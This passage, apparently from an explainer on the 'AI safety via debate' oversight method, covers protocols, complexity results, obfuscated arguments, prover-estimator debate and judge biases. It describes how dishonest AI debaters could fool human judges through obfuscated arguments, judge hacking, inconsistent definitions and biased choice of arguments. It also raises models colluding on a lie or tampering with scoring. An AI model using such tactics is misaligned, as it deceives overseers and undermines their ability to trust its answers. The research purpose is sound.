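3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
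4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model made the most useful true statements.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one model's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each model to win as often as it can.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one model expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or come up with the passport problem.

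Some of the rules would seem odd in a human debate. If Alice answered the point about express passports by switching to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali was better than Alaska. A model also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. This rule keeps the exchange short, but it requires the judge to rule against a model that made one impressive point and one misleading one, which people may find unnatural.

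In debate, both models can choose the true answer, whereas in consultancy an adviser with the wrong answer has to defend it. Researchers often assign one debater the wrong answer in experiments, but the game doesn't require this. Debate is also mainly a training method, and once training is over, a user can take a model's first answer without running a debate. To save people's time during training, Irving and colleagues suggest that another model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people decide only some of the debates.

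### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on a claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They think this should be tested in each setting. If it holds, a model that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training should lead both models to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The full case for an answer includes every objection to it, every reply to each objection, and so on. If each turn offered just two sensible statements, a 20-turn debate could go about a million ways, and the judge would read only one. That one is informative because the models chose their statements to win. If Alice had a better reply to the passport point, she would have used it. If Bob loses with his best objection, that is evidence that his weaker ones would have lost too.

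Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on all the ways the game could continue. But even a novice can count the score at the end of a game between strong players, and the result is some evidence about the moves that led to it. A game between weak players would provide much less evidence.

Debate also helps somewhat with claims that nothing is wrong, which a lone model can rarely support with short evidence. Suppose Alice claims that a program has no security holes. Bob can win by producing an input that breaks it, and the judge only has to run the program on that input. If Bob is good at finding holes and produces none, the judge has a reason to believe Alice, although Bob may have missed one.

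Sometimes the judge doesn't have to check a claim, because the opposing debater could expose it if it were false. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two players can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge can't. The players may tell the judge anything, and each may reveal one pixel, which they can't fake. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it, so if he leaves it hidden, he is in effect agreeing with her. In informal games the honest player usually won.

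In 2018 the researchers could test debate between models only on a much simpler task, recognizing the handwritten digits mentioned earlier. The judge, a program, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. Debate raised its accuracy to 88.9% when an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels.

### A ladder of harder questions

In the theory, the judge is H, the quick procedure that returns "yes" or "no". Each extra turn in the debate adds a level to a hierarchy of formulas.

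| Statements | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | The judge can answer the question q unaided. |
| 1 | There is an x with H(q, x) | A model can find an answer or argument x that the judge accepts. |
| 2 | There is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) | Alice has an answer that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. |
| 3 | There is an x such that for all y there is a z with H(q, x, y, z) | Alice has an answer and, for every objection, a reply that satisfies the judge. |

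The formula describes P when it has no statements and NP when it has one. Proof-or-verify oversight belongs in NP. In the holiday example, if a single model proposed the best destination, the judge would have to recognise it as the best.

Two statements make this much easier, because the judge only has to compare two destinations. If Alice doesn't name the best one, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only safe answer is the best. A third statement lets Alice point out a problem with Bob's suggestion that the judge had overlooked, such as the passport. Longer debates continue the pattern, with each of Alice's statements corresponding to "there is" and each of Bob's to "for all".

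If the number of statements may grow moderately with the size of the question, the ladder reaches a class called PSPACE. It contains every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One example is who would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Another is what state a simulated system will be in after an astronomical number of steps, if each state has a short description. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

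Irving and colleagues show that for any question in PSPACE, there is a quick judge for whom perfect play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question as one of these alternating formulas, and the formula describes the debate.

*AI Safety via Debate* offers its complexity argument as an analogy, not as a claim that real models could solve every problem in PSPACE. A human judge isn't a fast, error-free algorithm, and no model debates perfectly. Still, the analogy suggests that debate could settle questions beyond the judge's own ability, as long as the judge is reliable on the small questions that remain. People may not be that reliable, especially where they share a false belief.

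### Counting the primes up to a million

A counting problem from the 2018 proposal shows how a debate narrows a dispute. There are 82,025 primes from 1 to 2²⁰ (1,048,576), according to *Number of primes <= 2^n* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 to a judge who cannot count them.

Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. In one way the game could go, she hides the extra prime where it will look most plausible:

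| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | Sum the judge checks | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 43,391 | 38,635 | 82,026 | lower |
| 2 | 1 to 524,288 | 23,001 | 20,390 | 43,391 | lower |
| 14 | 1 to 128 | 18 | 14 | 32 | upper |
| 18 | 89 to 96 | 2 | 0 | 2 | lower |
| 19 | 89 to 92 | 1 | 1 | 2 | upper |
| 20 | 91 to 92 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lower |

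After 20 rounds, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so she loses. If she had claimed the correct total of 82,025 primes and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had to dispute a true count in every round, and her last claim would also have been true. Alice's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start.

The judge does 20 small additions and tests one number. If Alice worked alone and handed over a list of primes, the judge would have to test about a million numbers, because the list could omit a prime or include a number that isn't prime. Testing 20 numbers at random would find a single mistake about once in 50,000 attempts. A lone prover could do better with the cryptographic methods that Chen and colleagues build on, but those methods need extra conditions when some steps depend on human opinion.

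Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ would take 300 rounds. The judge could manage that, but the debaters couldn't compute the prime counts. Bob needs the true counts to know which half is wrong, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps. The OEIS table stops at 2⁹². The 2018 theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

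### When the honest model has limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption for the honest side. Its debates are doubly efficient because the honest model and the judge both do limited work. If solving a task takes T steps, some of which need a yes-or-no judgement from a person, the honest model needs only slightly more than T steps, roughly T log T. The judge asks people for a fixed number of judgements, however long the task is. Both results hold even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power.

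When every human judgement has a definite answer, the protocol is very simple:

1. Alice writes out every step of the work, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice's result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, Bob has no error to point out. In the primes example, Alice would write out a million tests and Bob would point directly to 91. This takes one round instead of 20, but it works only for ranges the models can check number by number.

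Brown-Cohen and colleagues are thinking of tasks such as drafting a long legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. With debate, a human expert would rule on only a few disputed sentences, however long the contract was. The related post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the danger with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice, but an equally skilled lawyer who wanted to expose him would have known where to look.

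Questions of human judgement often have no definite answer, so the main theorem allows people to disagree. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and tells the models to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its method. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

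Alice then needs a fair way to turn each estimate into a "yes" or "no" that the rest of the calculation can use. If she could choose, she might pick an unlikely but possible outcome at every step and reach a conclusion that an honest calculation would almost never reach. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. In the new protocol, each model supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, and the outcome is "yes" if it is no greater than Alice's estimate. The fractional part is random as long as at least one model picks its number at random.

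This version needs the final answer to be fairly insensitive to small changes in people's opinions. The number of human judgements grows with K², where K measures how strongly the answer can react to such changes. Even when K is 1, the judge must estimate the raters' opinion to within about a sixth of a percentage point. The proof uses about 20 million ratings of the disputed step and guarantees the right verdict at least 60% of the time, so reaching high confidence takes repeated debates. Researchers rarely try to keep such figures small in proofs like this. But "a constant number of human judgements" means that the number doesn't grow with the task, and it can still be very large.

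A more basic limit is that the task must consist entirely of steps a person could check, and the models must write them all out. A model may reach an answer in a few steps that no person can follow, while the version people can follow is far too long to produce. The models could start with the short version and break a step into smaller ones only when Bob disputes it, as in the prime-counting game, but this brings back the serious problem that a dishonest model can divide the work so that neither model knows which part is wrong.

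### How much of a debate must the judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more finely, using debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read from the models' statements or the original input to be sure of the right verdict when the honest model plays well.

A calculation can be written as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, then gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, looks up the gate's output and its two inputs, and applies the rule. If the circuit has about a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name one, so the judge reads a total of 23 bits. For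 a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits.

The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, a judge who reads fewer than 20 bits could never reach some of them, whatever path the reading took. The main theorem extends the result beyond single circuits to any question that a debate of reasonable length can settle, which means essentially all of PSPACE. Each such question has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

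The paper sums this up as around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. But 20 is closer to the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. If the judge's own checking procedure would take a circuit of a trillion gates, the method needs about 43 queries. That is still very few, but the models again need unlimited computing power, and Alice may have to write out an enormous number of gates.

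These results count different things as human judgement:

| Result | What counts as one judgement | How many the judge needs | Work for the honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues (2018) | a verdict on the whole debate | one | unlimited |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) | one yes-or-no answer from a person | a fixed number for any length of task | slightly more than solving the task |
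| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) | reading one bit | about the logarithm of the input's size | unlimited |

The 2018 theory treats the human judge, H, as able to read the whole debate quickly, though a real person might need an afternoon. The 2023 theory counts only the questions put to a person, however hard they are. Asking whether a comma is in the right place counts as one question, and so does asking whether a study's method is sound, which might take an expert a week. The models also predict many human answers during the debate, but these don't add to the count.

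In the 2026 result, the judge only reads bits and applies a fixed rule, without using human opinions. The theorem's 20 queries are therefore not equivalent to 20 decisions by a person, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total. The theorem shows that a judge can find the disputed point with very few queries, but it doesn't show how hard that point will be to decide.

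### Matched debaters who want to win

Bob can protect the judge only if he can refute Alice's lies, and Irving and colleagues warn that he may not be able to if she is much stronger. The easiest solution is to use the same model for both sides, so that any improvement in one also improves the other. Turn order can still favour one side, so a judge might hold two debates on each question, with the debaters swapping places. In the 2023 protocol, the honest model can face a far stronger liar, but only because the liar has to write out steps that a person could check.

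Bob must also be rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models for honesty instead, but a trainer who can't recognise an honest answer can't tell when to give that reward, and the models could collect it by agreeing on the same lie. In a zero-sum game, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lie, so he has no reason to go along with it.

That incentive could still fail during training. Once both models were honest, they might get little practice at exposing lies and lose the skill. A model that went back to lying would then win for a while. Developers of game-playing programs have sometimes dealt with similar cycles by keeping older versions as opponents. A capable enough model might also tamper with the scoring so that both sides won, which would remove the competition.

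A debater may have goals besides winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several winning arguments to choose from, and could pick the ones that also influence what the judge believes about another matter. In their mathematical model of the 2023 protocol, small biases in this choice don't affect who wins, but the information they convey can add up over many rounds. The judge can therefore reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else.

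### Disputes that can be narrowed

A debate has to end in a question that the judge can settle. For questions of fact, this requires some evidence that neither model can fake. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. If the dispute is about a long document, the models can quote short passages from it, as long as something guarantees the quotations are genuine.

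Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice can't keep moving to new objections, because she has committed to this lemma being the first mistake. The models go into more and more detail until their disagreement is about a single inference, perhaps involving functors, which mean nothing to the judge. If both models accept the premises, the judge may still see that the conclusion follows from them.

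The researchers expect this example to make readers uneasy, because a model might include a step that looks logical but isn't, and a judge who doesn't know what the words mean would struggle to notice. They also worry that a person might follow every step of a long debate but lose track of the overall argument.

Some disputes are too long or too vague to settle in the turns available. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge then reward a model that argues successfully that the question can't be settled. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If pleading ignorance were too easy, the models would learn to do it for every question, so the judge has to apply this rule carefully.

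Conclusions that rest on a lot of evidence are harder to narrow, because no single piece decides them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a paper she is wrong about. Ten picks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

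If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, an error about one of them would reverse the result, and checking one of the 50 at random would find that error only one time in fifty. The protocol from Li and colleagues therefore lets Bob win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual papers. Alice has to break her claim down so that a few errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Li and colleagues consider this a natural requirement, since people will sometimes misjudge a paper, and nobody should trust a conclusion that one such mistake could reverse. However, their protocol doesn't work for claims that can't be broken down this way, such as the claim that every clause of a long contract is sound. The 2023 protocol can handle these claims, but only if the models can check every clause themselves.

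In return, Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together well enough to pick papers at random, without knowing which paper she is wrong about. In the prime-counting game he had to know which half of the range was wrong, and in the 2023 protocol he had to find the faulty step himself. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than writing the argument did.

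## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

In a debate, Bob protects the judge by pointing out the flaw in Alice's argument. Sometimes he can be sure that the argument is wrong but unable to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, though they had already found ways to stop several other tricks. In one, a dishonest debater would say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. They stopped this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't tailor its answer.

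An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion with many plausible steps. A few are false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### Hiding the false step

One example is a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none from X upwards. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could repeatedly halve the range and find a factor within about 2,000 rounds, which would break a widely used kind of encryption.

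Bob can also argue for his own answer by proving that the quick test is reliable. Alice can reply that some step in his proof must be wrong, though she can't say which, and the judge hears the same objection from both sides. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so Alice's failure to find one would count in his favour. But the judge had no similar clue in the obfuscated arguments they built for their physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string.

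They also give a recipe in formal logic. Alice wants the judge to accept a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, which both debaters think is about 50% likely, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the "if" claim leads from a truth to a falsehood, so it is false. If A is false, the "if" claim counts as true, because logicians treat any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Alice can split each claim again the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps. Exactly one is false, and each step is equally likely to be that one.

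### Why the judge can't decide

Suppose a judge sees an argument with 1,024 steps and knows that either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The judge initially considers the two cases equally likely. The judge then checks steps at random, without making mistakes, and every step checked is true.

| Steps checked, all true | Judge's confidence that the whole argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
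| 1 | 50.02% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 512 | 66.7% |
| 971 | 95.1% |

An honest Bob can object that one of the steps must be false, although each is about 99.9% likely to be true. This doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge sides with Bob whenever he says this, Bob can defeat every long argument, including the sound ones. If the judge sides with Alice instead, she can win with any obfuscated argument for a false claim.

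A real judge would also make mistakes. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano sketched, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

### How far debate can then reach

Bob needs more computing power to solve this problem. With enough, he could factor RSA-2048 or check all 1,024 steps. A better judge wouldn't help, because the judge in the table is already perfect. The 2018 theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which is how debate can solve any problem in PSPACE.

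Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do what a fast algorithm can do, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a much smaller class called MA. In MA, a single prover writes out an argument, and a fast checker, which may use random numbers, reads it. This resembles NP, the class for proof-or-verify oversight. The second debater therefore doesn't expand the range of questions the judge can settle. If there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

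Such arguments can still be far too long for a person to read, but they have to be short compared with the computation available in training. Barnes and Christiano make an exception for arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws, because a random search would soon find a flaw in a wrong one. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

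The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making the models write out every step. For a large software change, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol they propose instead, changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, can then profit only by showing that his estimates are wrong. It works like this:

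1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few smaller claims. She also bets that Bob's probability for the original claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they go together. For example, he might say that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives each smaller claim a "true" or "false". If the result for the original claim differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice bet, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
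5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and that verdict settles the last bet.

Alice also earns a small opening reward, which is larger on average when her answer agrees more with Bob's first estimate. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the bet that the person settles is the largest.

The logic example shows why obfuscation stops helping Alice. Bob knows that F is false, so he gives it a 0% probability of being true. When Alice splits it in two, he says that exactly one part is false and gives each part a 50% probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his 0% for F, so she has nothing to bet against, whichever part she picks. His probability for each part rises to 75% after the next split, then 87.5%, and reaches 1,023/1,024 after ten rounds.

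A person then judges the last step. If Alice bets that Bob's figure is too low, she is right 1,023 times out of 1,024 and gains 1/1,024 of the stake each time. The one time she is wrong, she loses 1,023/1,024 of the stake. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

When Alice argues honestly for a true claim, Bob is eventually penalized for lying about it. If he gives the claim a probability of 0%, he can keep lying until the person contradicts him, or switch to the truth partway, which makes his probabilities inconsistent. Alice bets in the right direction throughout, and because the stakes rise, she gains more when he is caught than she lost earlier.

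The main theorem is that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of rounds and ρ is the factor by which the stakes rise. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 80% of that amount. She therefore does best by always telling the truth.

### When an argument is stable enough

This guarantee is conditional. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 200 of its clauses are sound, and they are. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one clause is bad and that he doesn't know which, so each is 99.5% likely to be sound. He is completely wrong about the contract but only half a percentage point wrong about any clause, so Alice gains very little by exposing him. An honest estimator would also give the same answer about an obfuscated argument, so the two cases look the same under the protocol.

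Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice to have a stable way of splitting the claim. A split is ρ-stable if randomly changing the true answers to the smaller claims, each with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, however the changes are correlated. Every split that an honest Alice might use has to meet this condition.

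Their example is a drug that counts as effective if most studies support it, and 400 of 600 studies do. To reverse the conclusion, the process has to overturn at least 100 of the 400. If it chooses 100 at random, each of the 400 has a one in four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion always changes. No process can reverse the conclusion every time with smaller changes to the individual studies, so ρ is 4.

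The contract is far less stable. A process that picks one clause at random and makes it bad has only a 1/200 chance of changing each answer, but it always reverses the verdict, so ρ is 200. Alice could lower ρ to 2 per round by halving the contract repeatedly, but she would need eight rounds to reach single clauses, and the factor of 2 would compound to 2⁸, or 256. A mathematical proof has the same problem because every step has to be right.

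Trainers need roughly ρᵈ debates to see a useful difference between honesty and lying, where d is the number of rounds of splitting, so a large ρ means many more debates. Suppose each claim rests on nine true pieces of evidence, any five of which would be enough. Then ρ is 1.8. Five rounds of splitting produce 59,049 small claims, but trainers need only about 19 debates.

A drawback of splitting a claim into many pieces is that the theorem's limit on Bob's computation grows exponentially. For q pieces, the limit contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two pieces and about 134 million for nine. Bob might manage with much less in practice, but the proof doesn't show how to train him. It only shows that a good enough Bob exists, by constructing him with a procedure that needs the true answers.

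An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem contained an error. Three of the current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the mistake. The definition above comes from the revised paper of July 2026.

If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from it. They suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

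### Can better rules do without stability?

The newer protocol from Li and colleagues, in which Bob either objects that Alice's claim is too sensitive or picks a part of it at random, needs the same kind of stability. Its guarantee is stronger in other ways, because honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

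A single debate still catches few lies. If ρ is 4 and Alice splits her claim three times, a false claim loses at least one debate in 64 on average, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% confidence. By comparison, if every claim rests on 99 papers, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 small claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if the debaters can only ask for human judgements and can't see how people arrive at them. Even with an honest Bob helping, he and the judge have to examine roughly ρᵈ of the small claims, which is about 200 clauses for the contract. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

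### Knowledge that doesn't come in steps

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. In the comments on their post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 report. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to avoid being fooled without also rejecting long, honest arguments, and the new protocol still rejects many of them.

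Some knowledge may have no supporting argument that a judge could follow. Barnes mentions unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing matching sentences in the two languages. It might translate a sentence correctly because it has absorbed patterns from a lot of text, even if no short chain of reasoning would show this to a judge who can't read the language. A physicist who has solved many related problems may likewise sense that an approach will get messy. Barnes thinks debate probably works poorly for this kind of knowledge. She and Christiano suggested looking for ways to establish general trust in what a model has learned from data, instead of verifying each conclusion through debate.

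Barnes also gives reasons for optimism. Her recipe may not work for every false claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that most later experiments were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so it isn't reassuring that they didn't report any.

Irving adds that Bob has to know whatever Alice knows. If she secretly knew which of the 1,024 steps was false, she could steer the debate to it, bet that Bob's 99.9% was too high, and win almost the whole final stake. The two models therefore need to be well matched, as in the original form of debate. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can read her reasoning.

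### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Larger commercial models judged the final claims. Neither player clearly learned its role. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

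Guan and Hou's results don't establish their claim that the failures come from a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn in training, and aren't simply due to scale. The models were tiny by current standards, and a prover that can't split a claim sensibly would fail under almost any rules. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to make accurate predictions instead of rewarding it for beating the prover, which departs from the theory. They acknowledge that they kept the debates too short for obfuscated arguments to arise, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol defeats such arguments.

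## What if the judge is wrong in predictable places?

Debate makes the question a person has to answer much smaller, but the person still has to answer it correctly. The protocols described so far end with someone ruling on a clause, a study or a number, and they treat that ruling as correct.

### One wrong belief about one number

The judge in the prime-counting debate has 21 steps to do. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time gets all of them right 81% of the time. If the errors are random, having three people do each step independently and taking the majority answer raises this to 99.4%.

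Now suppose the judge's only mistake is believing that 91 is prime. This is an easy mistake to make, because 91 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and doesn't appear in the usual multiplication tables. Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes, which is one too many, and in every round she adds the extra one to her count for the half that contains 91.

| Alice's claim | Half that Bob disputes | Last question for the judge | Winner |
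|---|---|---|---|
| 82,026 (false) | always the one with 91 | Is 91 prime, as Alice says? | Alice |
| 82,026 (false) | at some point, the other one | Is Alice right about some other number? (She is.) | Alice |
| 82,025 (true) | always the one with 91 | Is 91 not prime, as Alice says? | Bob |

The judge is wrong about only one of the 1,048,576 numbers, 91. Yet the false claim wins every debate, and the true claim loses whenever Bob steers the debate to 91. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to answer 82,026. A judge who tested random numbers would almost never pick 91, but the debaters choose which number the judge tests, so they can pick it every time. When a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors, researchers call it judge hacking.

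Bob can take one more turn and point out that 7 × 13 is 91, and a judge who can multiply will change their mind. The dangerous errors are therefore the ones the judge still holds after the opponent's best correction. These might well include mistaken views about which research methods are sound or what counts as fair.

### Beliefs that the opponent can't shift

Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 what would happen if Alice opened with a false statement that the judge already believed. Belief bias would make the judge too generous to her arguments and too harsh on Bob's. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, Bob's case might also rest on a premise that both models accept but the judge doesn't.

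In their theory, a judge only needs to reach some threshold of ability, and beyond it the models' own ability sets the limit. They didn't know whether people are above that threshold, and they suggested several remedies in case people aren't:

- Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
- Give more weight to better judges. Earlier studies had partly predicted people's belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
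- Change the instructions or the conditions. People can score higher on science tests when the instructions focus on what is known and not on what they believe.
- Train the judges, or let them improve with practice.
- Find out which questions people can't judge confidently.

A majority vote doesn't help if most of the judges think 91 is prime. To find the better judges, Irving and colleagues suggested comparing each one with a majority vote or testing them independently. The comparison could backfire by marking down the one judge who knew that 91 isn't prime. Research on how judging conditions affect belief bias is also mixed. Some studies found that time pressure affects it and another didn't, while one found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced it.

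Irving and colleagues also expected well-trained debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias. This would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as jargon and padding shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

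Some arguments may require a way of thinking that the judge has never learned, which is harder to deal with than unfamiliar words like "functor". For example, combining many weak pieces of evidence correctly takes some probability theory. A debater would have to convince the judge that this theory is sound before using it, and Irving and colleagues thought that might be impossible.

A judge may also lose track of a long debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand any three in a row but never the whole. In theory this is enough to judge the debate, but in practice people who judge this way may make more mistakes.

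UK AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case for debate describes how a dishonest debater could exploit a judge who sees only small claims from an argument. The debater could define the same word differently in different parts of the argument. Each claim would be true under its own definition, and the judge wouldn't notice that the claims don't fit together. Cross-examination, in which an opponent questions a saved copy of the debater, can prevent this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

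Irving and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing on questions that people can't judge: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." They suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate, because a debate isn't working if each new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end. That test would miss the judge in the prime example, who is certain throughout.

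### When debate works perfectly and the answer is wrong

Irving returned to the problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He models the person as a random function, H, which gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. M is the full procedure that debate is meant to shorten. In the example about primes, M tests every number up to 2²⁰ by asking the person about it, then adds up the results.

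The theorems about debate aim to show that a short debate gives the same result as M(H), the result of running M with the judge's answers. If the judge thinks 91 is prime, M(H) is 82,026, and the debate gives the same figure. The claim that M(H) is safe to rely on needs a separate defense.

For M(H) to be safe, M has to avoid the person's systematic errors, for example by asking whether 7 × 13 is 91 instead of whether 91 is prime. Irving thinks this is a lot to expect of M. He considers a more realistic case where a procedure would be safe if people made only random errors, but people are systematically wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones.

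His proposal lets Bob overrule the person on a set of questions that Bob picks, which can make up at most a share ε of the total. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with his own. An honest Bob would pick 91 and defeat the claim of 82,026.

A dishonest Bob can use the same power to defeat a true claim. If Alice correctly claims there are 82,025 primes, he can pick 89, rule that it isn't prime, and win. Alice can't defend any exact count under this rule, but she can still defend a looser claim. If ε is 0.1%, Bob can overrule about 1,000 answers, too few to defeat the claim that there are at least 80,000 primes.

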